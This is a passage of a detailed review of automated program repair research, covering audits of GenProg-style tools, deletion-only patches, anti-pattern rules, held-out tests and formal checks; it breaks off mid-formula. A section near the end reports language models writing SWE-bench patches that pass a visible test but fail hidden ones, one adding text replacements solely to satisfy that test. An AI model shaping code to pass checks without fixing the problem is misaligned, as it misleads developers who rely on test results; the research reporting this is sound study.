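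Some of the benchmark's 105 defects are also odd targets for repair. Qi and colleagues count 36 as deliberate changes to what a program does, like the removal of two-digit years from python. In these cases the earlier version had no bug, and the tests it fails describe behaviour that the developers introduced later. Without these 36, GenProg and RSRepair each correctly repair one defect, and AE repairs two. Other defects are real but minor. One makes python raise the wrong kind of error, and three in wireshark exist because a developer left a debugging option on.

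The audit covers only five of the 100 RSRepair runs on each defect. Qi and colleagues say in the thesis that an initial look at the remaining patches revealed nothing new, but they give no figures. Their sample is enough to show that most of RSRepair's patches were wrong, though they could have missed a rare correct patch for another defect.

Two of the auditors, Long and Rinard, had also developed competing tools, SPR and its successor Prophet, and the auditors cited both as evidence that richer search spaces work better. They also introduced Kali, a tool that only removes functionality and did at least as well as the three tools under review. Having competing tools gave the auditors a reason to judge GenProg harshly, and no independent panel checked their reading of the code. However, they published the new tests and their analysis of each patch, and they thanked Weimer for comments on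 a draft.

### Corrections and later evidence

GenProg's developers have since deprecated the 105 defects in the 2012 version of the benchmark. On GenProg's *Experiments* page, they discourage using these defects in new work and direct researchers to a replacement that "includes important corrections".

The replacement is ManyBugs, a set of 185 defects in nine programs. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues present it in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* (2015), where they describe the 105 defects as an initial subset and say they modified the defect scenarios and validated all of them more rigorously. The corrections were still incomplete when Qi and colleagues submitted their paper. The harness no longer counted a php crash as a pass, but it still ran the tests on the patched interpreter, and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

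The errata on the benchmark's download page, *ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs*, do not dispute the audit's counts. They concede that some of the test suites are "inadequate for making strong claims about correctness" and call libtiff's particularly weak. They thank Qi and colleagues and link to their stricter harnesses. They also say that the benchmark relies on the original developers' tests because its creators did not know enough to specify exactly what each program should do, and they describe the stricter checks as based on the auditors' "intuitions and insights" about desired behaviour. This caution is fair for borderline cases but hardly applies to a patched interpreter that exits as soon as it starts. In 2017, Le Goues and three colleagues published a two-page note on the benchmark that addresses some of the audit's points and includes results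 from other harnesses.

A separate group found a similar pattern in Java at about the same time. Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) ran their own implementations of GenProg, Kali and Nopol on 224 bugs from the public Defects4J collection. The tools produced test-passing patches for 41 of the bugs. Qi and colleagues report that the group analysed 42 patches by hand and found only eight undoubtedly correct. That rate, 19 percent, is about three times the audit's 6.6 percent, but the programs, tests and mix of tools all differed, so the gap is weak evidence about any one tool. After 2015, papers on repair tools routinely reported how many patches were correct as well as how many passed the tests.

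## Patches that delete functionality

Qi and colleagues worked out what each plausible GenProg patch did and found that most had the same effect as one simple change, either deleting a statement or block or inserting a single `return` or `exit`. This was hard to see at first because GenProg works on preprocessed C, which is long and hard to read, and a single patch may combine several edits.

| Tool | Plausible patches | Equivalent to one deletion or early exit | Share |
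|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 110 | 104 | 95% |
| RSRepair | 44 | 37 | 84% |
| AE | 27 | 22 | 81% |
| **Total** | **181** | **163** | **90%** |

A patch that deletes functionality is usually called a functionality deletion. The term also covers patches that force a branch to go one way, which disables the code on the other side. Of the 163 deletions, 11 were correct, as was one of the 18 other patches. Those 18 were more elaborate but no more likely to be correct, although the sample is small.

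AE's checks for equivalent patches were too shallow to detect when a complicated replacement amounted to removing a feature.

### Why deletion passes

Deleting a statement from a deterministic program can only change the results of tests that execute it, so the deletion is plausible exactly when all of those tests pass without the statement. This is hard to satisfy when several tests use the statement's feature and check the result. But Qi and colleagues often found that only the failing test exercised the feature, so the deletion only had to make that test pass. One such patch removed nullhttpd's handling of POST requests.

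A patch that deletes code can also pass even when many tests execute that code. Several of the benchmark's defects are safety checks that reject some valid inputs. The failing test uses one of those inputs, and no test uses an input that the check should reject, so a patch that deletes the check can pass.

| Input | Original program | Tested? | With the check removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary and valid | accepts | yes, by the passing tests | accepts |
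| valid, but the check is too strict | rejects | yes, by the failing test | accepts, correctly |
| dangerous | rejects | no | accepts, and the harm follows |

A coverage report would not show this gap. The passing tests take one branch of the check and the failing test takes the other, so the report counts both as covered.

Human developers can work with such tests because they know what the feature is for and would not remove it to fix one case. Qi and colleagues conclude that a test suite may be good enough for human developers but too weak for a repair tool that has no other information.

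### What the deletions broke

GenProg's developers had reported that their patches did little harm. The audit found several kinds of damage.

In the most serious cases, the patches removed an over-strict check, turning a minor fault into a security hole. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for integer overflow. Removing it reopened CVE-2006-2025, a vulnerability from an earlier version of libtiff that let a remote attacker run code on the victim's machine. In the BASIC compiler fbc, removing an overly cautious check allowed a buffer overflow that the check had prevented.

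Other patches removed ordinary features. The patched gzip could no longer decompress what Qi and colleagues call "non-zero files", which is most of what people use gzip for. Patches for two lighttpd defects and one php defect also damaged standard features. In each case, the feature had mishandled one kind of input before the patch, and the tests included that input but no normal use of the feature.

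Some patches deleted the code that gives a variable its first value. The program then reads whatever is in memory, which may be harmless on the machine that runs the tests but cause a failure elsewhere. AE's patch for the fbc defect does this. Qi and colleagues describe two similar patches from GenProg's 2009 papers, both close to the toy example. In the game atris, a call to `sprintf` writes the name of the user's settings file into a buffer, which overflows if the home directory's name is longer than 2,048 characters. GenProg deleted the call, so the program tries to read its settings from a file with an uninitialized name. In flex, which generates text scanners, GenProg deleted a `strcpy` that saved part of the input, and flex could no longer parse its input file.

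Patches for one wireshark defect and one php defect stopped errors in memory management by deleting the code that frees the memory. The patched program usually leaks memory and may eventually run out of it. This can be a reasonable tradeoff for a program that runs briefly, and Qi and colleagues note that human developers often delete such code too when a memory error is hard to fix. They also see some benefit in a lighttpd patch that lets the server start when its configuration file contains an unknown setting, instead of stopping with an error.

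The audit shows what each patch broke but not how many users would have noticed. GenProg's developers had tried to measure this for php by replaying a day of traffic.

### Kali, a tool that can only delete

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only delete code, to test whether most plausible patches do only that. If they do, Kali should find about as many as GenProg. Kali serves as a control because it cannot add program logic, so anything GenProg achieves beyond Kali's results could be credited to GenProg's ability to copy code.

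Kali can make three kinds of edit:

- set the condition of an `if` statement to true or false, so that the same branch always runs;
- insert a `return` before a statement, which returns NULL if the function returns a pointer, and 0 or −1 if it returns an integer;
- remove a statement, along with any statements inside it.

Kali runs the tests and uses the results to rank the statements it might edit. Qi and colleagues explain that a statement ranks higher the more failing tests execute it. Ties go to the statement that fewer passing tests execute, and then to the one that runs later in the failing tests. Kali keeps the top 500 statements across all files. It tries every change to a condition, then every inserted `return`, then every removal, following the ranking within each group. It runs the failing tests first on each candidate patch and abandons the patch at the first wrong output.

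In the toy example, Kali would start with the only `if` statement, which checks whether the record has a comment. Setting the condition to true leaves the overflow in place. Setting it to false stops the copy from running, and all four tests pass. Kali would accept this patch by its second attempt, and the program would lose every comment.

Kali's search never exceeded 1,700 candidate patches for a benchmark defect, compared with tens of thousands for the earlier tools. It usually found a patch within tens of minutes. Unlike Kali, GenProg also needed a developer to name the file to repair.

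Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three. AE had the same counts, while GenProg had found plausible patches for 18 defects and correct patches for two. Kali's 27 include every defect for which GenProg or RSRepair had a plausible patch.

The comparison with GenProg is slightly unfair because Kali ran with the corrected test scripts. GenProg had stopped as soon as the faulty scripts accepted a patch, and might have found a plausible one if it had continued. But the faulty scripts affected only libtiff and php, and Kali's result holds without those two programs. On the other six, Kali found plausible patches for 14 defects, GenProg for 10 and AE for 15, and each tool produced one correct repair.

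On this benchmark, copying code and searching through combinations of edits achieved almost nothing that deletion could not. The one clear exception is the php defect in URL parsing, which AE repaired by copying a statement and Kali could not repair at all. Two or three correct repairs per tool are too few to rank the tools by correctness, but the audit does show that a count of plausible patches means little unless we also know how many of the same defects a tool like Kali can patch. Qi and colleagues did not recommend Kali as a way to obtain correct patches.

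### The same control on Java bugs

Some of the tests for the 105 C defects were unusually poor, so the result might not have applied elsewhere. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison on the 224 Defects4J bugs that Durieux and colleagues had used in 2015. The bugs come from four open-source libraries with a total of 12,182 tests.

Martinez and colleagues ran three tools. jGenProg and jKali are Java versions of GenProg and Kali. Nopol changes the condition of an `if` statement or adds a condition before another statement, using a constraint solver to construct it. Together, the tools patched 47 of the 224 bugs. The researchers examined the first patch each tool found for each bug, 84 in all.

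| Tool | Bugs patched | Correct | Incorrect | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| **Patches in total** | **84** | **11** | **61** | **12** |

The 11 correct patches repair nine different bugs. One researcher judged each patch and then defended the verdict to a colleague. This work took more than ten working days. If they disagreed or lacked the expertise to decide, they recorded the patch as unknown. Even if all 12 unknown patches were correct, almost three quarters of the 84 would be wrong.

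One of the wrong patches changes a method that draws random samples and returns them in an array. The original method crashed if a sample's type did not match the array's. The library's developers changed the array's type, while jKali deleted the line that stores each sample, so the method returns an array of empty entries. The patch passes because the test checks only that the array has one entry, not what the entry contains.

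jGenProg does better against its control than GenProg did in C, with five correct patches to jKali's one. In one case, a method called another method without an argument that it needed. jGenProg found the right call elsewhere in the same class and copied it, producing exactly the developers' fix. Martinez and colleagues take such cases as evidence that GenProg's basic idea is sound.

Their patch-by-patch results also show that a deletion-only tool can help flag suspect patches from other tools. jKali patched 20 of the 27 bugs that jGenProg patched, and only one of jGenProg's patches for those 20 was correct. On the seven bugs that jKali could not patch, jGenProg got four right. A jGenProg patch was thus much more likely to be correct when jKali had failed on the same bug. Nopol showed no such difference, with two correct patches among the 14 bugs that jKali also patched and three among the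 other 21. This may be because the conditions Nopol adds can fit the test data too closely without deleting anything.

Martinez and colleagues similarly use jKali to identify bugs whose tests don't specify enough of the intended behaviour. They list 21, all the bugs that jKali patched except the one it repaired correctly. They argue that repairing such a bug correctly requires information beyond the tests.

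The researchers had built all three tools themselves. They ran jGenProg, which searches at random, only once on most bugs. Ten more runs on each of five unrepaired bugs produced no further patches.

### When deletion is right, and what a wrong deletion reveals

Deletion is the right fix when the code should not be there. Two of Kali's three correct patches removed the obsolete php check and python's support for two-digit years, as the earlier tools had. The third fixed php code for joining two strings, which treated an empty first string as a special case and wrongly returned nothing. Qi and colleagues explain that Kali made the program always use the general case, which handles an empty string correctly. The php developers corrected the special case instead, with the same effect.

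Deleting code is rarely the correct fix. In *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair*, Ginelli, Martinez and colleagues (2020) ran jKali, a repair tool that removes code, on 1,918 failed builds from real Java projects, each with exactly one failing or crashing test. jKali found a patch that passed the tests for 52 of the builds, and two of these patches were correct.

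That is a success rate of under 3 percent, compared with 26 percent for Kali on the C benchmark and 10 percent for jKali on Defects4J. Ginelli and colleagues think that small, selected benchmarks had made passing the tests by deleting code look easier than it is. Their result is compatible with the audit's 90 percent, because they measured how often a deletion can pass the tests, whereas the audit measured what share of the passing patches were deletions.

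They also worked out why each wrong patch had passed:

| Reason | Builds |
|---|---|
| The tests checked too little | 24 |
| The failing test was flaky, meaning that it fails only some of the time | 11 |
| The test itself was wrong | 9 |
| The patch stopped the test from reaching its check | 6 |

In one build, a test failed because it expected the wrong speed in a vehicle report. jKali deleted the line that returned "false" in the program's comparison function, which the test used. All reports then counted as equal, so the test passed. In another build, a test checked a property of an object only if the property was present. jKali deleted the line that set the property, so the test skipped the check. Both patches altered the test's outcome by changing code it relied on, much as the broken php interpreter had with GenProg's test script.

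A wrong deletion can still help a developer find the bug, because it shows that the failure disappears when a particular piece of code does not run. Often the code should run only under certain conditions, and the developer has to work out which. In two of the benchmark's defects, one in lighttpd and one in php, Kali deleted code that the developers had placed inside an `if` statement. Qi and colleagues classified 13 of Kali's 24 incorrect patches as changing the same line as the developers' fix, five as changing the same function, and another five as changing a different function with some connection to the fix. They considered only one patch uninformative.

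Ginelli and colleagues found much less overlap. In the 14 builds where they could identify the developers' fix and it did not change a test, only four had a deletion patch that shared any changed line with the fix. Part of the gap may come from generous counting in the audit, which treats a changed condition as a match even when the developers changed only the code that the condition controls. Three of the audit's 13 matches are also the near-identical wireshark debugging defects. A deletion patch is therefore more reliable as a hint about the cause than as a guide to which line needs changing. The hint can also point to a fault in the tests, since in 19 of the 52 builds the developers fixed the test or its data and did not change the program.

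### Forbidding deletions

If most wrong patches have a recognizable form, a repair tool could refuse to produce them. Tan, Yoshida and colleagues (2016), in *Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair*, tried this. They read the plausible patches that GenProg and SPR had produced for GenProg's benchmark, looked for features that appeared in wrong patches and almost never in correct ones, and condensed them into seven forbidden edits:

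| Forbidden edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Delete an exit or error statement | removing `exit(-2)` after an error message |
| Delete a control statement | removing a whole `if` statement or loop |
| Delete the only statement in a block | removing the line that records a failure |
| Delete an assignment that a later `if` depends on | removing the calculation whose result the `if` tests |
| Delete the update of a loop counter | removing `x++`, so that the loop may never end |
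| Insert an early `return` or `goto` | returning just before the call that reports an error |
| Insert a condition that is always true or always false | adding `&& !(1)`, which disables a branch |

SPR can modify conditions and has many more correct patches in its search space than GenProg, but it also deleted features. In 39 percent of its wrong patches, it inserted a condition that is always false. A richer search space gives a tool more ways to delete functionality as well as to fix the bug correctly.

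Tan and colleagues added the rules to both tools. For GenProg, they used AE's search method to avoid randomness. They tested the tools on 49 defects from CoREBench, a collection of bugs in widely used C programs such as grep and make, and on about 40 from GenProg's benchmark.

| | GenProg | GenProg with rules | SPR | SPR with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 3 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Plausible but incorrect | 73 | 70 | 59 | 57 |
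| Changes the same line as the developers\* | 1 | 15 | 2 | 10 |

\*Counting only defects where the rules changed the tool's result.

The rules barely changed how many patches were correct, but they made the wrong patches less destructive and more informative. GenProg's patches removed less code with the rules than without them for 19 defects, and SPR's did for 10. The rules also excluded 40 percent of GenProg's candidate patches and 28 percent of SPR's. When a tool found the same patch with and without the rules, it was about one and a half times faster with them.

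SPR gained its extra correct patch on a php defect, where it had originally inserted an early return just before a call that reports an error. A rule forbade that edit, so SPR kept searching and found the correct fix. For the libtiff overflow check, the rules left SPR with no patch. This was an improvement, because the original patch had disabled a branch and the correct fix was outside SPR's search space.

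GenProg lost the correct patch that removed the obsolete php check, because that patch deletes an `if` statement, which the rules forbid. GenProg returned a wrong patch instead. The fix for python's two-digit years also deletes an `if` statement, but Tan and colleagues still credit GenProg under these rules with a correct python patch, so the rules may not have blocked every such deletion.

Tan and colleagues tested a simpler remedy on the CoREBench defects by turning off GenProg's delete operation. GenProg often inserted early returns instead, which skipped as much code as a deletion would have removed. With the full set of rules, GenProg removed less code for five defects and matched the developers' line for seven, while the version without deletion never did.

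A later study, *Anti patterns for Java Automated Program Repair Tools*, added the rules to a newer version of jGenProg. The number of plausible patches for 14 Defects4J bugs fell from 67 to 29, and the average repair time fell by 23 percent. The fall in plausible patches is useful only if the rules remove wrong patches and keep correct ones.

A tool that strictly followed the rule against early returns would reject many correct security patches along with the deletions, because many fixes for memory errors consist of a conditional `return` in front of a call. Tan and colleagues illustrate their rule with a patch of this form. In the toy example, the rules would correctly stop GenProg from deleting the copy or inserting `return 0;` before it, but the correct patch also inserts an early return, for comments that are too long.

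## Experiments with tests the repair tool never saw

Judging patches by hand is slow, and critics can dispute each verdict. A few weeks after the audit appeared, Smith and colleagues published an experiment that replaced the human judge with a second test suite. The repair tool's patch must pass every test in one suite, and the held-out suite then measures how well the patched program handles other inputs. One of the four researchers, Claire Le Goues, was also the lead author of GenProg, a tool they were evaluating.

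The method needs programs with two thorough, independent test suites, which real software rarely has. Smith and colleagues built IntroClass, a collection of such programs, from homework in an introductory C course at the University of California, Davis.

### The IntroClass experiment

| Assignment | Lines in the instructor's solution | Instructor's tests | KLEE's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| checksum of a string | 13 | 6 | 10 |
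| digits of a number | 15 | 6 | 10 |
| grade for a score | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| median of three numbers | 24 | 7 | 6 |
| smallest of four numbers | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| number of syllables in a word | 23 | 6 | 10 |

About 200 students took the course. They could submit a program as often as they liked before the deadline, and each time a server showed them how many of the instructor's tests it passed, but not what the tests were. The submissions therefore include many buggy versions along with the student's own later fix. Smith and colleagues kept every version that passed at least one test in a suite and failed at least one, which gave them 998 buggy programs.

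The instructor wrote the first suite from the text of the assignment, dividing the possible inputs into classes and choosing one input from each. The second suite came from KLEE, a symbolic execution tool. KLEE treats a program's input as an unknown, derives the conditions for reaching each branch, and solves them to produce an example input. With a few tests added by hand, this suite covers every branch of the instructor's solution.

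Running both suites on the 998 programs produced 8,884 failures. The program printed the wrong output in 8,469 of them (95 percent) and crashed with a segmentation fault in only 76. An oracle that looked only for crashes would have missed nearly all of these failures, although short homework programs do little with memory and so have few chances to crash.

In the main experiment, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (called RSRepair in the audit) tried to repair the 778 versions that failed at least one of the instructor's tests. The tools received a random 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the instructor's suite, always with the same proportion of passing and failing tests. Each tool ran with 20 random seeds on every combination of version and percentage, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool (778 × 4 × 20). AE uses no randomness, so it had one attempt per program.

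| | GenProg | TrpAutoRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that gave a patch | 25.9% | 31.1% | 35.7% |
| Programs patched at least once | 59.9% | 57.1% | 35.7% |
| Held-out tests passed, median patch | 75.0% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| Held-out tests passed, mean | 68.7% | 72.1% | 64.2% |

A patch that fails even one held-out test is incorrect. The median patch passed 75 percent of these tests, so at least half of the patches were incorrect.

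### What made patches better or worse

Both tools produced better patches when they had more of the instructor's tests. The trend was statistically clear but, like every trend in the study, explained little of the variation between patches, so the share of the suite a tool had used was a weak predictor of any particular patch's quality.

The source of the tests mattered more. Smith and colleagues also swapped the two suites, using KLEE's tests for repair and the instructor's tests for evaluation. The patches then did far worse on the held-out tests. KLEE's suite was about as large as the instructor's and covered every branch of the correct solution, so neither size nor branch coverage obviously explains the difference.

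GenProg's repair of one student's median program shows a gap in KLEE's tests. The original program returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, as in (8, 2, 6). Using KLEE's tests, GenProg removed one of the conditions for returning the first number and made the program return the third number in most cases where the first was larger than the second.

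| Input | Correct median | Student's program | GenProg's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2, 6) | 6 | nothing | 6 |
| (6, 2, 8) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| (8, 6, 2) | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Only one of KLEE's six tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. Three of the other five tests contain repeated numbers. The instructor's suite has 2, 6 and 8 in all six possible orders, so it reveals that the patch is wrong. The patch made one of the instructor's failing tests pass, but it made two passing tests fail.

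With another seed and the same tests, GenProg made the program return the third number whenever neither of the other two had qualified. This second patch is correct on every input. Smith and colleagues call it reasonable except for the program's checks for equal numbers, which they consider wrong, but if two of the three numbers are equal, that number is the median. Both patches passed all of KLEE's tests, and GenProg found one before the other by luck.

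The more tests a program passed before repair, the more likely TrpAutoRepair was to damage it. Programs that had passed most of their tests often did worse on the held-out tests after the patch. Part of this is unavoidable, because a patch to a nearly correct program can fix few failures but break much that works. It is still a practical problem, since software in use usually passes most of its tests.

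The evidence on GenProg is less clear. The paper concludes that both tools tend to break good programs and improve poor ones, but its trend line for GenProg slopes slightly the other way. On that line, GenProg on average worsened programs that started below 75 percent and barely improved those that started above it.

### Students, smaller patches and voting

Smith and colleagues also ran the held-out tests on the students' final submissions, since the students had faced much the same task as the tools. Many students had also overfitted, and the difference between students and tools was not statistically significant, though the tools' results varied less. The paper's text and the caption of its figure contradict each other about which group had the higher mean. In an earlier technical report on 956 of the bugs, Smith and colleagues wrote that the students overfitted more than the tools when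 the tools used the instructor's tests, but they dropped that claim from the published version.

The comparison is also uneven. The tools could run the tests any number of times, while the students saw only a score. But the students had read the assignment and could reason about it.

GenProg's developers had suggested that trimming a patch to its smallest form would reduce overfitting, because a smaller change has less room for special cases. Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches before and after trimming and detected no difference on either suite. Part of the reason is that even a patch that deletes one line may remove a feature.

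They also tried combining patches. Whenever 20 runs of a tool gave at least three patches for a program, they built a version that ran all the patched programs and returned the most common output. For GenProg, this was no better than a single patch. Voting helped only with the patches TrpAutoRepair produced using KLEE's tests, and the gain was negligible. When the tests were good, the patches for a given bug were too similar for voting to correct their mistakes.

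### What held-out tests add to inspection by hand

Some suites in the audit's benchmark checked only an exit code. The IntroClass suites check the output and were written with care, but the tools still overfitted. Held-out tests also let researchers judge tens of thousands of patches by the same standard and change one condition at a time. The measurement doesn't require anyone to interpret the code, and others can repeat it.

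A patch that fails a held-out test is wrong, but a wrong patch can still pass them all, because they check only six to ten more inputs. The held-out scores therefore make the tools look better than they are. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that this limit is permanent, because without a full specification any test suite can check only part of a program's intended behavior.

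The programs are also tiny, and a 20-line program gives GenProg few statements to copy. Smith and colleagues tried giving the tools more code to copy from, but this changed neither how often the tools found a patch nor how often the patch overfitted. That answers one objection, but the experiment did not measure how often patches to large programs are wrong.

Smith and colleagues advised later researchers to withhold some tests from the repair tool, including some that run the same code as the failing test. Held-out tests of unrelated features would not detect the damage from a deletion, which occurs in the code around the defect.

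### Repair by symbolic execution

GenProg, TrpAutoRepair and AE all try edits until one passes. Semantics-based repair tools instead work out from the tests what a faulty expression should have evaluated to, and then construct an expression that does so. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, tested whether these tools overfit as well. Their main subject was Angelix, which works in three steps:

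1. It picks a few suspicious expressions, such as the condition of an `if` statement, and replaces them with unknowns.
2. It runs some of the tests symbolically to find which values of the unknowns would make each test pass.
3. It uses a constraint solver to build expressions that produce those values, and prefers ones that resemble the original code.

Suppose a test requires an expression to equal 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both x and y − x satisfy this. If the original code was x − y, Angelix would choose y − x because it is closer to the original, but the test gives no evidence that the programmer meant y − x.

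Le and colleagues also tested SemFix, an older tool, and two versions of Angelix, called CVC4 and Enumerative, that replaced the engine used in the third step. They used 225 of the IntroClass programs and about 650 from Codeflaws, a collection of entries to online programming contests. For Codeflaws, the tools worked with the tests that contestants could see, and the organizers' private tests were held out. A patch counted as overfitting if it failed at least one held-out test.

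| | IntroClass patches | Overfitting | Codeflaws patches | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angelix | 81 | 75% | 81 | 54% |
| Angelix with CVC4 | 71 | 80% | 91 | 84% |
| Angelix with Enumerative | 59 | 81% | 92 | 87% |
| SemFix | 99 | 90%\* | 56 | 68% |

\*The paper's counts for the individual assignments add up to 87 percent.

Overfitting therefore also occurs in tools that do not guess. Le and colleagues suggest that CVC4 and Enumerative did worse than standard Angelix because they ignore the original expression and may replace it with something very different.

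The number of tests seemed to matter less for Angelix than for GenProg. On IntroClass, 84 percent of Angelix's patches overfitted when it had a quarter of the instructor's tests, and 79 percent when it had three quarters. Le and colleagues infer that semantics-based tools may be safer than tools like GenProg when the tests are weak, which is a generous reading because the failure rate was high throughout.

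One of their examples also shows how much a single test can matter. Angelix generated a wrong patch for a program that computes the median when it used a quarter of the tests. It generated a correct one when it used half of them, because the larger set added the input (8, 2, 6).

Angelix normally starts from two tests and adds others only if a candidate patch fails them. Le and colleagues had it use all the available tests from the start. Overfitting fell from 75 to 70 percent on IntroClass but rose from 54 to 81 percent on Codeflaws, where Angelix also produced many more patches. They think this is because a Codeflaws program has only three visible tests on average, compared with about 40 held-out ones, so an expression that fits all the visible tests can easily be wrong.

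In another experiment, Angelix's three engines voted on patches for nine bugs in real Java programs. A patch counted as correct only if it was equivalent to the developers' own. Voting did better than any single engine, perhaps because different engines vary more than repeated runs of one tool. But for one bug, two engines agreed on a wrong patch and outvoted the correct one.

### Checking patches against formal specifications

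A formal specification defines what must be true of the output for every allowed input. For the program that finds the smallest of four numbers, the result must be one of the four and no larger than any of them. Specifications like this are easy to write for homework programs but very hard to write for a web server.

*An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria* (2025) used specifications to check new patches for IntroClass programs. Zemín, Godio and colleagues translated each patched program into C# and ran Pex, a bug-finding tool that uses symbolic execution to search for an input that violates the specification. When Pex found one, they ran the untranslated patched program on that input to confirm the failure.

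They also repeated the repairs with much larger test suites. With the median program, for example, they added all 125 combinations of three integers from −2 to 2, and then all 1,000 from −5 to 4. The table shows how many patched programs had a correct patch.

| Tool | Instructor's tests | With about 100 more | With about 1,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 30 of 127 | 10 of 256 | 11 of 193 |
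| Angelix | 23 of 89 | 33 of 36 | 16 of 20 |
| Nopol | 6 of 32 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The fourth tool, AutoFix, generates its own tests from the specification. It offered only one patch, which was wrong.

With the instructor's tests, about a quarter of the programs that GenProg or Angelix patched had a correct patch. Adding about 100 tests eliminated nearly all of Angelix's wrong patches and led it to ten more correct repairs. The audit had found that better tests left GenProg with almost no patches. Whether better tests help therefore seems to depend on whether the tool can build the right patch once the tests have ruled out the wrong ones. With 1,000 extra tests, Angelix ran out of time on 69 programs, up from five, and repaired fewer.

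Zemín and colleagues took the expected outputs for the extra tests from a correct version of each program. Someone repairing a real bug does not have a correct version.

GenProg's results with the larger suites are hard to believe. It patched twice as many programs with them as with the original suite, even though any patch that passes a larger suite also passes the original. Zemín and colleagues attribute this to GenProg's randomness. Zemín, Gutiérrez Brida and colleagues reported in *An Analysis of the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, a shorter conference version of the study, that GenProg timed out on every program with either of the larger suites. In that version, which still contained duplicate programs, GenProg correctly repaired only 18 of 1,143 faults. Eight of those repairs only corrected text that a program reads or prints.

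The specifications also allowed a check on how reliable held-out tests are. Zemín and colleagues examined the Angelix patches that Le and colleagues had published, which numbered 2,120 after duplicates were removed. Of these, 422 passed the instructor's tests, but Pex found inputs on which 342 of the 422 (81 percent) were wrong. The exact percentage deserves some caution, because many of the patches were for the same few programs and Zemín and colleagues could not match the files to particular experiments. Counting programs instead of patches gives a similar result. Of the 61 programs with a patch that passed the tests, only 16 had one for which Pex found no such input.

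Pex can miss errors too. A program verifier instead tries to prove that a program meets its specification on every input. In *Exploring True Test Overfitting in Dynamic Automated Program Repair using Formal Methods* (2021), Nilizadeh, Leavens and colleagues applied one to patches from seven repair tools for Java. Each program in their data set is a small variation on a formally verified program and has exactly one bug. Nilizadeh puts the number of buggy programs at 597 in *Test Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2021), a doctoral dissertation on the same subject.

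Nilizadeh and colleagues found that about 59 percent of the patches that passed the tests were correct, while the rest did not meet the specification. The share of correct patches was much higher than in any of the IntroClass studies with their original tests. The reason is uncertain because the tools, programs and tests all differed. One possibility is that a program with a single bug is easier to repair than a beginner's homework, which may have several.

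### Language models and hidden tests

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied the same question with language models and real software in *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported problems in open-source Python projects. For each task, a model wrote a patch and, separately, a test meant to reproduce the problem. The project's own tests remained hidden.

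With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the visible test, which a model had written from the problem report, but 50 of these (21.8 percent) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, 176 patches passed the visible test and 58 of these (33.0 percent) failed the hidden tests. Both models are now old. Some of the failures may be due to errors in the visible test.

Ahmed and colleagues then had the models use the test results to revise patches that had failed the visible test. Claude's revisions made 22 more patches pass that test, but about two thirds of them failed the hidden tests. Some revisions also broke correct patches, so the net gain was only four solved tasks. In one case, the model added three text replacements only to satisfy the visible test.

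The models overfitted less often than Angelix had on IntroClass, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Unlike GenProg and Angelix, the models could read a description of the problem as well as run a test.

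## Counting plausible and correct patches in the search space

In a 2016 study, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, two of the MIT auditors, counted the plausible and correct patches in the search spaces of their own tools, SPR and Prophet, for defects in GenProg's benchmark. They let the tools keep testing candidates after the first success, for up to 12 hours. The counts therefore included patches that the tools could have accepted, beyond the accepted patches that audits and held-out tests cover.

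### How SPR builds its search space

SPR ranks a program's statements by the same rule as Kali and keeps the top 200. At each of these it considers several kinds of edit, one at a time:

- tighten or loosen the condition of an `if` statement;
- put a condition in front of a statement, so that it runs only sometimes;
- insert a conditional `return`, `break` or `goto`;
- insert code that initializes memory;
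- replace a variable, constant or function with another;
- copy a statement from elsewhere and replace one value in it.

GenProg cannot make most of these edits because it cannot write a new condition. Testing every condition at every statement would take too long. In *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis*, Long and Rinard therefore leave the condition blank at first and check whether any condition could work there.

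They illustrate this with a crash in php. The constructor for a date period takes either three arguments or a single string. Php told the two cases apart by checking whether the string's length was above zero. A call with one NULL argument failed this check, so php treated it as a three-argument call and followed a pointer that it had never set. SPR repaired this in four steps:

1. It loosened the check to "the length is not zero, or *blank*". It then ran the failing test several times, making the blank true or false at different moments, until the output was right.
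2. It recorded the values of nearby variables each time php evaluated the blank, in failing and passing tests.
3. It looked for a comparison that matched the recorded pattern and found `isostr != 0`, which is true whenever php has received a string.
4. It ran all 6,975 tests, and they passed. The patch is equivalent to the developers' fix.

In the first step, SPR tries at most 11 patterns of true and false for each failing test. If none works, it drops that blank and every condition that could have filled it. This eliminated more than 99 percent of the blanks. Without this shortcut, SPR would have had to test 34 times as many candidates for the date defect.

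SPR's standard conditions mostly check whether a variable equals some constant. The bounds check in the toy example needs `>` and a call to `strlen`, so SPR could not produce it.

### How Prophet learns a ranking

SPR tests its candidates in an order that Long and Rinard chose by hand, starting with changes to existing conditions. Prophet has the same candidates but learns the order from human patches. For *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, Long and Rinard collected 777 bug fixes from eight open-source C projects. During training, Prophet compares each human fix with other edits it could have made nearby, and adjusts its weights so that the human fix scores highly. Four of the eight projects are also in the benchmark, so when Prophet repaired one of them, it was trained without that project's fixes.

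A candidate's score is proportional to

$$0.98^{\,r}\cdot e^{\,\theta\cdot\varphi}$$

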